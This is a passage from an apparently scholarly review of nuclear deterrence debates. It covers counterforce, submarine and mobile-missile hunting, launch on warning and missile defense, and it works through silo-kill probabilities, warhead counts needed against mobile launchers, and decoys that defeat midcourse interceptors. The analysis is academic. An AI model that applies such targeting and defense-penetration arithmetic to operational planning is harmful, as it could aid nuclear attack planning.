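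Their point about small arsenals explains little about the superpowers after parity, because both had large arsenals. For the 1970s and 1980s, their case depends mainly on whether large, hidden forces were becoming easier to find.

Two other critics look beyond the nuclear balance to what governments wanted their weapons for. Mark Bell (2021) studied Britain, South Africa and the United States after they acquired nuclear weapons, and concluded that the weapons gave each government more freedom to pursue goals it already had. How a government used this freedom depended on the threats it faced, its alliances, and whether its power was rising or falling. Francis Gavin (2020) emphasizes the ambitions of the United States, which had promised to protect distant allies and hoped to stop them from building their own bombs. He argues that if it had settled for parity with the Soviet Union, few allies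 would have believed that it would risk its own destruction for them.

Jervis had recognized that promises to allies were the hardest case for his theory, so Gavin's explanation challenges the theory less than Green's does. Castillo suspects that if the United States had not relied on nuclear weapons to protect Europe, the arms race would still have happened but would have been much less intense.

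### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

The theory gave submarines and mobile missiles a special role because an attacker would have to find them before it could destroy them. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) used declassified histories, officers' recollections and press reports to reconstruct how hard the United States tried to find these weapons, and argued that it did much better than most scholars believed.

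The US Navy's hunt for Soviet submarines depended on how sound travels in water. Sound slows as the sea gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises, and it bends toward the layer where it is slowest. Noise in this layer can carry for hundreds of miles, and the Navy placed a network of underwater microphones to pick it up. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. From the late 1960s into the 1970s, the Navy used the microphones to locate a submarine roughly, then narrowed the search with patrol aircraft and quiet American submarines. One of the American submarines then followed it, in some cases for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following.

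The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with Delta submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect them there, and the sea was too shallow for sound to travel far. The Americans built ships that towed long, sensitive listening arrays, developed portable networks of microphones, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. They could still try to pick up a Delta as it left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines, knew which were in port, and had its own submarines trailing those at sea. According to *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005), the Navy's strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted the missile submarines to pressure Soviet leaders in a crisis or early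 in a war.

The hunt for mobile missiles began later. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile ICBM, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent program to attack such weapons. The goal, according to a declassified National Security Agency history, was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. Analysts mapped the roads and launch sites that vehicles of more than 100 tons could use, and listened for radio traffic between the launchers, their escorts and headquarters. Because this might locate a launcher only roughly, the plan was to blanket the area with nuclear warheads before the launcher could drive away. The Air Force therefore studied how to retarget its missiles faster, and a 1988 analysis suggested that it could redirect ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. A stealthy drone designed to watch the launchers continuously was still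 in development when the Cold War ended, and the government canceled it.

Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time, but the goal for mobile missiles gives some idea of how far short it would have fallen. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 288 road-mobile missiles with one warhead each and 33 rail-mobile missiles with ten each in 1990. If the United States had destroyed 75% of both, about 150 warheads would have survived; if it had destroyed 50%, a little over 300 would have. Glaser estimated that destroying a modern society would require hitting tens to a few hundred targets. The program could therefore have met its goal and still left the Soviet Union with enough mobile warheads to do that, even without counting its silos, submarines or bombers.

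This calculation assumes that the survivors would have received an order to fire. According to one source that Long and Green cite, American intelligence once found a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let it block orders to the strategic forces, until the Soviets apparently fixed it. Much of the record is still secret, including two blacked-out pages on mobile missiles in the agency's own history. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, warned that skeptics would object to how often Long and Green relied on words such as "likely" and "could have." There is good evidence that individual submarines were often easy to follow, but much weaker evidence that the United States could have destroyed all of them and the rest of the Soviet nuclear forces at the same time.

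Ross thought that such capabilities probably make the nuclear security dilemma worse, since a rival that fears for its hidden forces will feel compelled to build more. Sagan saw an unexpected benefit in hunting Soviet submarines. It drove them back toward their own coast, which gave the United States more warning of an attack from the sea and more time to get its bombers and command aircraft off the ground. Green generally agreed but noted that the older submarines near the American coast never stopped patrolling.

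### Doubt, leverage or error

A state might build the same missile out of fear for its own forces, a wish for bargaining power, or a misunderstanding. If the superpowers competed mainly because they doubted their forces would survive an attack, the theory needs only a small correction, which is that mutual vulnerability dampens the security dilemma only when both governments are confident it will last. But such doubt better explains why the United States buried missiles deeper and sent more of them to sea than why it aimed missiles at Soviet silos.

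The best-documented American doubt about retaliation was largely mistaken. In the late 1970s many analysts warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own. After such an attack, American bombers and submarines could still have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. The analysts replied that a president left only with weapons suited to hitting cities would not dare use them, because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. They called the years before new American missiles arrived a "window of vulnerability," and this fear helped justify the MX missile and the more accurate Trident II.

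Podvig compared American estimates of Soviet missiles with Soviet records. In 1976 an outside panel called Team B had challenged the intelligence agencies' view of Soviet accuracy, and later estimates became more alarming. The agencies credited the improved missiles of the late 1970s with an accuracy of 220 to 280 meters, but in Soviet tests it was about 400 meters. In 1981 they reported that if the Soviet Union fired two warheads at an American silo, it would have a 75 to 80% chance of destroying it. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991. Some projections also gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice the actual number.

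Podvig found that Soviet leaders chose the new missiles after a fierce internal dispute, which participants called the "small civil war," over whether to keep vulnerable missiles useful only for striking first. They decided on hardened silos that would let them retaliate. He concluded that they had no plan for winning a nuclear war and lacked the forces to do so. The records are better evidence of capability than of motive, since better accuracy was a main aim of the later missiles and retaliation against cities would gain little from it. But the episode closely resembles the danger Jervis saw in land-based missiles with MIRVs, because a force that one side built largely for its own safety looked to the other like preparation for a first strike. This supports his account of the security dilemma better than it supports his later expectation that mutual vulnerability would calm it.

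Error cannot explain all of the competition. Officials who wanted cruise missiles partly because they were hard to verify, or who hunted submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin, were looking for leverage. To the extent that leverage was the aim, making both sides' forces safer would not have ended the competition, because each government would still have wanted to look more willing than the other to take risks. Green's archival evidence makes it difficult to believe that presidents were mostly dragged into competing. It does not show that the leverage was worth the money, and Jervis's advice may still have been right, since Green himself thinks the United States never escaped the stalemate.

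The critics agree with Jervis that major war between nuclear-armed states has become unlikely. *Just Like Yesterday* notes that all four books make this concession, and Lieber and Press put it most strongly. The concession is awkward because it is not obvious why the peace should hold if the stalemate is fragile, the existing order ambiguous and the pressure to compete intense. Green himself observes that other features of the period, such as the division of the world between two great powers, could also explain the peace.

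The review's answer is the fear of losing control, which Jervis had also relied on. Even a leader who hopes for a nuclear advantage can worry that conventional attacks would accidentally threaten the other side's nuclear forces and set off a nuclear war. Intense competition can add to this worry, because both sides know that weapons are vulnerable and that a frightened government might use them. The review acknowledges a difficulty with this explanation, which is that it requires leaders whose control over their forces is poor enough to get them into dangerous confrontations but good enough to let them stop in time.

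## How would a disarming strike work, and has it become easier?

To disarm a nuclear-armed state, an attacker has to find its weapons, reach them before they can be fired, and destroy nearly all of them. Alternatively, it could cut the communication links that would carry the order to fire. The United States got better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, but a strike would probably still have left enough weapons to destroy a modern society. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that disarming strikes have since become much easier.

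States have protected their arsenals in three main ways. Hardening means putting weapons where only a very close explosion can destroy them, such as in a reinforced silo. Concealment means hiding or moving them, for example on submarines or truck-mounted launchers. Redundancy means having enough weapons, of enough different kinds, that some should survive any attack. Lieber and Press claim that greater accuracy has made hardening largely ineffective, and that remote sensing by satellites, drones and other sensors is making concealment less effective. They add that redundancy has shrunk because the great powers cut their arsenals after the Cold War.

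Leitenberg's *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* points out that a state's counterforce capability depends on both sides' forces. It varies with the number of hardened targets, the accuracy and power of the attacking warheads, and whether the victim waits out the attack or fires its own missiles before they are hit.

### Destroying a silo

The textbook formula for the chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

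chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. Circular error probable (CEP), the usual measure of accuracy, is the radius within which half the warheads land. The formula assumes that warheads scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in every direction.

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is 50%. Halving the CEP raises the ratio to 2 and its square to 4, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A bigger bomb is a much less efficient way to get the same result, because the lethal radius grows only with roughly the cube root of the explosive power, so doubling the radius takes a warhead about eight times as powerful.

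The table uses an invented lethal radius of 200 meters.

| CEP | One warhead | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 600 meters | 7% | 14% |
| 400 meters | 16% | 29% |
| 200 meters | 50% | 75% |
| 100 meters | 94% | Over 99% |

According to the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If accuracy and explosive power account for the whole change, the formula implies that the lethal radius grew about fivefold relative to the CEP. Achieving that through explosive power alone would have required a warhead about 120 times as powerful. The brief attributes the improvement to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position at launch.

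American land-based missiles improved less than submarine missiles because they were more accurate to begin with. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, reports that in Lieber and Press's model, roughly a quarter of the land-based missiles and nearly all the submarine missiles would have missed a silo in 1985. In the model for 2017, neither kind misses.

Submarine missiles that can destroy silos undermine Jervis's view that a state could show peaceful intentions by relying on submarines, because a rival can no longer assume that the submarines are there only to retaliate.

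Accuracy also reduces fratricide, in which one nuclear explosion destroys or deflects other warheads arriving at the same target. During the Cold War, fratricide made it hard to improve the odds of destroying a silo by sending several warheads at it. The first might miss but still explode, and the blast and debris could ruin the next one. Lieber and Press argue that fratricide rarely matters when warheads don't miss. A warhead that works destroys the silo, and one that breaks down in flight usually doesn't explode near the target, so the next can arrive undamaged.

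### Strikes with few casualties

According to this argument, a disarming strike might kill relatively few people. Many Cold War analysts assumed that fallout from an attack on hundreds of silos would kill millions of civilians. Most of that fallout comes from explosions close enough to the ground for the fireball to draw up soil, which becomes radioactive and drifts downwind. A warhead that explodes higher up avoids most of this fallout, but it has to be accurate to destroy a hardened target from that height.

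Greater accuracy also permits smaller warheads. An earlier article by Lieber and Press, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), puts the smallest explosion available from the American arsenal at about 300 tons of TNT. A 300-kiloton warhead is a thousand times as powerful, but its lethal radius is only about ten times as large. The smaller weapon can therefore destroy the same target if it lands about ten times closer.

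A nuclear strike would still be dangerous, because some missile bases are near towns, one error could cause a warhead to explode on the ground, and any retaliation would fall on cities. But a leader who believed that the attack itself would kill few people would have one less reason to reject it, and Ludvik thought this made a first strike much more attractive in a crisis.

If weapons are this accurate, an attacker might not need nuclear ones. Ludvik thought improvements in conventional weapons could become the greater threat in the long run, because governments that considered destroying an enemy's nuclear arsenal in past crises strongly preferred to do it without nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press agreed that conventional weapons had improved enormously but thought they still fell far short of nuclear ones. By their figures, the most powerful American conventional bomb explodes with the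 force of only three to five tons of TNT, so it must hit a hardened target directly. Jamming, bad weather and air defenses could make it miss.

That last point also applies to their own model. In the table, interference that doubled the CEP from 100 to 200 meters would cut the chance of destroying a silo from 94% to 50%. Nuclear missiles with self-contained guidance are much harder to jam than bombs that rely on satellite signals, but no country has tested hundreds of these missiles at once against an enemy trying to interfere.

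### Two hundred silos and four submarines

The policy brief says that plausible strikes could eliminate even a force of 200 hardened silos. If the attacker sends two warheads to every silo, 400 in total, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo, the chance of destroying any one silo is 99%, as long as the two warheads fail independently.

On average, two silos survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%. Sending a third warhead to each silo raises that chance to about 82%, but the attacker then needs 600 warheads, and all of them must arrive within a short time.

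Suppose the victim also has four missile submarines and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all four is about 81%, so with two warheads aimed at each silo, the chance of a completely successful strike falls from 13% to 11%. Missing a submarine is also much worse for the attacker than missing a silo. A silo holds one missile, while a submarine may carry a dozen or more, often with several warheads each, and could destroy a large part of a country by itself.

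The assumption that every warhead fails independently is also doubtful. An error in a guidance program or in the estimate of how strong the silos are could affect the whole attack. For example, there might be a 10% chance of a hidden fault that lowers the success rate for each silo from 99% to 80%, which would leave about 40 silos intact. Test flights could reveal some of these faults, but the attacker would learn about the rest only during the war.

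### When would an attack pay?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mainly studies the race to build advanced AI, but includes a simple model of a nuclear standoff for comparison. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking. If waiting is worth roughly zero, attacking pays only when

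V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to be worth more than 102 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success. That threshold falls to about 12 at a 90% chance and about 2 at 99%. Better accuracy and sensors can therefore weaken deterrence long before a disarming strike is certain to work.

A strike on the 200 silos alone has a 13% chance of complete success, so the prize would have to be worth about 650, more than six times the damage from full retaliation. Including the four submarines raises the required value to more than 800.

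These figures are so high partly because the formula counts any retaliation as full damage. A failed strike on the silos will usually leave only a few missiles. If each surviving missile instead destroyed one city, a loss of 5 units, and the attacker got its prize anyway, an average of two surviving missiles would mean a loss of 10. A prize worth more than 11 would then be enough to justify the strike. Most of the disagreement about counterforce is about which of these calculations is closer to how leaders think. Kennedy's caution over Cuba in 1962, when American planners expected only a few Soviet weapons to survive, suggests that leaders treat the loss of even a few cities as close to unacceptable.

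The assumption that waiting is worth zero works in peacetime but may not hold in a war. If waiting carries an expected loss of W, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)D − W) / π. With W = 10, the prize needed to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success falls from about 12 to about 1. At a 50% chance, it falls only from 102 to 82. Wohlstetter's worry about governments that are afraid to wait is therefore most serious when the strike is likely to work.

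Lieber and Press have such a war in mind. If the leaders of a weaker nuclear-armed state faced prison or death after a defeat, American leaders might expect them to use a few nuclear weapons to stop the war, and would be tempted to destroy the weapons first. The formula suggests that they would have reason to strike. But the weaker side can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to use its weapons before it loses them.

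### Finding a launcher on the road

Truck-mounted launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press say the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can get the data to commanders much faster. Radar satellites can take images at night and through clouds. In 2021, SpaceNews reported, an American analyst used images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European radar satellites, to study roads and what he took to be a wind farm at a new Chinese silo field. Unlike a silo, however, a mobile launcher may have moved by the time a missile arrives.

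Lieber and Press tested whether sensors could follow launchers by mapping how much of North Korea's road network the sensors could observe. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) questions their assumption that satellites passing every 24 minutes, aided by drones and other aircraft, could track launchers whose crews use concealment and deception.

A rough calculation shows how the time between observations affects the number of warheads an attacker needs. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometers per hour and a missile takes 15 minutes to reach it. If the last satellite image is 24 minutes old when the missile takes off, the launcher could be 26 kilometers away by the time the warhead arrives. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, covering the whole circle the launcher could have reached takes at least 75 warheads. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, nine warheads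 are enough, and if a drone also watches it until the missile takes off, four are enough. An attacker that could also redirect the warhead in flight might need only one.

Whether a search finds mobile missile launchers depends as much on terrain and the launcher crews' training as on satellites. Crews can learn when satellites will pass overhead, hide in tunnels between moves, and put out decoys that look like launchers on radar. A drone can watch one place for much longer than a satellite can, but it has to survive in enemy airspace.

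The size of the country also matters. As Ludvik noticed, Lieber and Press admitted in a footnote that their results for North Korea cannot be applied directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China is about 80 times as large as North Korea. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined China's DF-31 missile and a proposed American system of radar satellites. He doubted that the satellites could track the launchers persistently, but he thought the American arsenal was so large that the launchers were still not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack.

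These studies do not establish that either hiding nuclear weapons or finding them has a lasting advantage. MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis on remote sensing, describes a competition between survivable arsenals and counterforce weapons that began with the nuclear age. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) calls this coevolution, meaning that the missiles and the methods for finding them change in response to each other. An estimate will therefore exaggerate the danger of a disarming strike if it assumes current sensors but outdated hiding methods, and understate it if it assumes the reverse.

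### Finding a submarine

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) is the most detailed recent assessment of how an attacker would hunt submarines. It divides the hunt into searching an area, detecting a submarine in it, and following that submarine for as long as a crisis or war lasts. The attacker can fail at any of these stages, and the defender can interfere with each one.

A hunter can find a stationary target by sweeping the area once in parallel lines, but a submarine may move into water that the hunter has already searched. If both move randomly, the chance of success after a time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The hunter needs about three times T for a 95% chance and more than four times T for 99%, and the chance never reaches 100%.

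Suppose a hunting submarine travels at 10 knots and can detect anything within 10 kilometers on either side, which is generous for a quiet target. It would need nearly four months to sweep a million square kilometers once, and about eleven months to have a 95% chance of finding one submarine. Ten hunters could reach 95% in about a month. But American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers. If the area were 30 million square kilometers, ten hunters would need almost three years to have the same chance, much longer than a submarine's patrol.

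**False alarms** slow the search. A sensor's computer has to classify each faint sound as a submarine or the sea, and Stefanick notes that a wide search can involve millions of these decisions every hour. At a million an hour, a computer that wrongly reports a submarine once in a million decisions would still raise 24 false alarms a day. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real submarines. Software can improve this tradeoff but cannot remove it, because some of the information is lost in the noise before it reaches the sensor.

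After finding a submarine, the hunter has to follow it quietly. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the hunter must maneuver to work out where the target is. This is difficult unless the hunter is quieter and faster than the target. American submarines had this advantage over Soviet ones for much of the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China. The collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic in 2009 gives some idea of how quiet modern submarines have become.

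Active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, works better against quiet targets than listening alone. But the target can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo. Underwater drones could add sensors, but they generally lack the endurance to follow a submarine for weeks, and they may reveal their position when they communicate.

Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect than American ones, so both countries keep them near home in protected waters called bastions. An intruder hunting them there also has to avoid being found. Stefanick uses probability theory to compare the two searches. If the defender's sensors find intruders at four times the rate at which an intruder finds missile submarines, there is an 80% chance that the intruder is found first. Even if the intruder finds a missile submarine, the submarine can lead it past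 friendly sensors, a maneuver that CIA analysts called "delousing" during the Cold War.

The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to about 50 in 2022. In a war, they would also have to attack ships, strike targets on land and protect supplies. For these reasons, Stefanick expects new technology to help defenders more than hunters over the next 20 years. Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real improvement, and that the improvement was gradual. He thought a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades was "highly unlikely."

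CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, however, argues that sensors that do not rely on sound could expose the submarines. A submarine leaves a wake that can slightly change the temperature of the water and sometimes the surface of the sea, and its steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field. But Stefanick writes that the magnetic effect is detectable only nearby, and he found no evidence that radar can reliably search the open ocean for a deep, slow submarine by its wake. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study, warned that hiding missile submarines may become impossible by the 2050s, when submarines now under construction will still be in service.

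Climate change may help submarines hide. According to EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*, warmer surface water changes the path of sound and can create "shadow zones" that sonar does not reach. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines this effect and notes that it matters because new submarine projects take decades and missile submarines could become obsolete if they became easy to detect.

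The case that submarines are safe seems to me stronger, at least for the next two decades, because an attacker has to follow all of them at once. But secrecy limits the evidence on both sides. Ludvik observed that it forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War cases, and most outside experts believed Soviet submarines were safe while the US Navy was following them. Submarines in port are also easy targets, so a country with six missile submarines but only one at sea has only one that is hidden.

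### Which arsenals are in danger?

Lieber and Press began in 2006 by modeling what they considered the hardest case, an American first strike on Russia. They used the same kind of calculation that had predicted stalemate during the Cold War and found that a strike could destroy even Russia's large arsenal. They have been more cautious since. In their 2016 article, they concede that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given enough time and motivation. In their policy brief, they expect the most powerful states to keep secure forces while weaker ones struggle to do so.

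Stated this way, the claim mainly limits how many pairs of states Jervis's theory covers. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas still challenged the idea of a new era, and Lieber and Press defended their article in the same exchange.

Ludvik accepted the trends but doubted that they had the political effects Lieber and Press feared. Small nuclear arsenals have always been vulnerable, and stronger enemies have sometimes considered destroying them, but none has done so in a crisis. He attributed this to several other restraints, above all the fear of conventional retaliation. North Korea, for example, could shell Seoul even if it lost every nuclear weapon. The absence of such strikes is reassuring, but it comes from a period when a disarming strike was usually harder and would have killed many more people.

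China is the most important case between these extremes. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter concluded that Washington should not try to preserve some ability to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They argued that the attempt would provide little protection, because China could counter most American improvements, and that it would worsen political relations and add to the pressure to escalate in a crisis.

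The arithmetic supports Glaser and Fetter's case against damage limitation when the weaker side can afford to build more warheads. Suppose China has 100 warheads that can reach the United States and a U.S. attack stops 90 of them, so that 10 arrive. If China builds up to 400, the United States has to stop 97.5% to keep the number at 10. Outside estimates put China's total arsenal at roughly 260 warheads in 2016 and about 600 in 2025. Much of that growth came after Glaser and Fetter wrote, and it has made damage limitation even harder to achieve.

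Lieber and Press could answer that if war comes anyway, losing 10 cities would be terrible but much better than losing 50. Glaser and Fetter's case therefore depends on whether pursuing damage limitation makes war more likely. Suppose a war without damage limitation would do 100 units of damage and has a 1% chance of happening, for an expected loss of 1 unit. If damage limitation cuts the damage to 60 units, the country is better off only if the chance of war stays below about 1.7%. Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to settle the question, but a small increase in the risk of war could cancel a large reduction in its damage.

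### How threatened states respond

The simplest response for a government that fears losing most of its nuclear weapons to a disarming strike is to build more. South Korea has spent almost a decade developing conventional missiles that could destroy North Korea's nuclear weapons before launch. In August 2024, according to Bowers and Hiim (2024), North Korea celebrated the delivery of 250 new nuclear-capable launchers to its frontline units. Kim Jong Un had other reasons for wanting the launchers, so this case alone can't show how much South Korea's missiles influenced him.

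A state can also add targets without building a missile for each one. In the late 1970s, American planners proposed moving 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters. An attacker that could not tell which shelters held missiles would need 4,600 warheads to hit each shelter once. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* described the plan as a shell game and noted the main objections, which were that it would have been very expensive and that the Soviet Union might have built enough warheads to hit every shelter by the time the shelters were finished. Empty silos and decoy launchers work the same way. They can also alarm a rival, which may not know how many are empty and may prepare for the worst.

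Dispersal helps only if it happens before the attack. Many countries keep most of their mobile launchers in garages and most of their submarines in port to save money and avoid accidents. Moving them out during a crisis makes them safer, but it can look like preparation for war, and it gives a nervous opponent a reason to strike before they leave.

**Launch on warning** means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. It costs little for a country that already has warning satellites and radar, and it can make even accurate enemy missiles almost useless against silos, because the silos will be empty when they arrive. In Tan's formula, if launch on warning lowers an attacker's chance of success from 90% to 10%, the prize needed to justify an attack rises from 12 to 910.

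The danger is that the warning might be wrong. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take 10 or 15 minutes. Officers have to detect it, check the signal and reach the head of government, who may then have only a few minutes to decide. On November 9, 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because a training program was running on them by mistake. Officers checked other sensors and found that nothing was coming.

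William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, opposed launch on warning. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American land-based missiles were under attack. He also believed planners had given too little thought to the targets. If the Soviet Union had already fired its missiles, the American ones would hit empty silos, and their explosions could destroy American warheads sent later. Launch on warning can therefore be an effective threat but have little military value if a government carries it out.

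A state may also fear for its command system more than for its missiles. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have made NC3 (the network that detects attacks and sends launch orders) especially vulnerable. Conventional attacks could damage it even if the attacker did not intend to start a nuclear war. A government that fears this may adopt Brodie's remedy and let commanders fire without orders, despite the risk of an unauthorized war.

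These responses can raise the risk of war even if no disarming strike would work, because governments act on what they fear an enemy can do. A state that is safe from such a strike may still put its missiles on hair-trigger alert if it cannot be sure of that. A rival that is sure it would never attack may then see the alert as a threat. Secrecy makes this security dilemma worse, because neither side can prove that its submarines are safe or its sensors weak without revealing how they work.

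Lieber and Press accept that counterforce can provoke arms races and dangerous deployments. They argue that American restraint would achieve little, because the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also essential for conventional war, and the United States will keep improving them anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that restraint could remove a rival's fears, but a weaker reason to add more nuclear counterforce. A government can limit how many silo-destroying warheads it deploys, or keep its submarine hunters out of a rival's bastions, without giving up its satellites.

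A rival's fear is also dangerous in years when nobody is considering an attack. Suppose a country that relies on launch on warning gets one convincing false alarm a year and has a one in a thousand chance of acting on each one. Over sixty years, the chance that it starts a nuclear war by mistake is about 6%.

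## Can missile defense remove a state's vulnerability?

Unlike a counterforce strike, which targets missiles before launch, missile defense tries to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. If a state could do this reliably, mutual vulnerability would end even if its rival's silos and submarines were perfectly safe. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defenses over about seventy years. None has proved able to stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

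### Where a defender can hit a missile

An intercontinental missile launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether the United States could stop it during any of the three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket engines burn and give off a bright plume. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and lasts less than a minute.

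A terminal interceptor has so little time to reach a warhead that it must be based near whatever it protects. It might defend a missile field or a capital, but defending all of a country's cities this way would require interceptors near every one.

The main American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, intercepts warheads in the midcourse phase, which gives the defender the most time. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each one releases a device designed to destroy the warhead by colliding with it. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a decoy balloon made of metal-coated plastic travels alongside a warhead at the same speed. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, or break up the rocket's last stage to create debris that looks like a warhead on radar.

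Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and nine balloons that the defender cannot tell apart from it. The defender then has 44 interceptors for 100 objects. Even if every interceptor hits its target, five or six of the ten warheads should get through. Firing again at whatever is left helps little if the sensors cannot tell whether the first shot hit a warhead or a balloon. The attacker could also set off a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers, which would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers across. The system's early-warning radars could not track anything in or behind the cloud.

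Hitting a missile in the boost phase avoids the decoys, because the missile has not released them yet, but the interceptor must arrive while the engines are still burning. The liquid-fuel engines of North Korea's Hwasong-15 burn for 289 seconds, while the solid-fuel engines of the newer Hwasong-18 burn for only about 170. After the defender has detected the launch and worked out where to aim, an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15 and about 120 to reach the Hwasong-18.

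Land-based interceptors would have to be in China or Russia to get close enough to North Korean missiles. Interceptors on drones off the North Korean coast could reach the Hwasong-15, and engineers could design them not to threaten Russian or Chinese missiles. In Jervis's terms, observers could distinguish this defense from a threat to a great power. But these interceptors would be too slow to stop a Hwasong-18 launched from many of its possible sites.

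Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but they never stay there. To have one within range whenever a missile takes off, the defender needs a great many. The Society estimated how many for several North Korean attacks:

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
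| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the size of the salvo because only the interceptors overhead at that moment can respond. If the launches were at least 200 seconds apart, newly arriving interceptors would replace those already used. Solid fuel quadruples the number in the first column because an interceptor with about half the time covers about half the distance, and so about a quarter of the area.

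These estimates mostly favor the defense, since they assume that interceptors always work and that nobody tries to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities, though a better choice of orbits might cut the numbers by as much as half. One of the two people who led the study under its chair works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of missile defense, but an official estimate is in the same range. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) designed a system with 7,800 orbiting interceptors that could engage only ten targets at once, or 780 interceptors per target.

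### The price of one more missile

Jervis's cost-exchange ratio shows who is likely to win a race between missiles and defenses. In round numbers close to the Society's, an attacker might add one missile for $20 million, and the defender would need 500 more interceptors in orbit, at $20 million each, to stop it. The defender would spend $10 billion, a ratio of 500 to 1. The Society put the ratio at 1,000 to 1, although its own estimate of $100 billion to $180 billion for a defense against ten Hwasong-15s gives between 500 to 1 and 900 to 1 at $20 million per missile.

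Satellites are getting much cheaper. SpaceX's plans for its Starlink network implied a cost of about $3 million a tonne, including launch, less than a tenth of what the Society assumed for interceptors. If interceptors became ten times cheaper, perhaps because AI systems helped to design and build them, the ratio would still be 50 to 1. It would reach 1 to 1 only if each interceptor cost $40,000. The $20 million figure for a missile may be too low, but even if the missile, warhead and silo together cost $100 million, the ratio would be 100 to 1 at the original interceptor cost.

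A rich country can still win an unequal arms race against a poor one. The American economy is roughly a thousand times as large as North Korea's, so the United States could in principle spend 500 times as much as North Korea, but it could not outspend China by that ratio.

Supporters of missile defense reasonably object that a government should weigh the cost of an interceptor against the city it saves rather than the missile it destroys. One warhead over a large city could kill a million people, so a defense can be worth almost any price, as long as the attacker does not respond by building more missiles. The cost-exchange ratio matters because it indicates how cheaply the attacker can do so.

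### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

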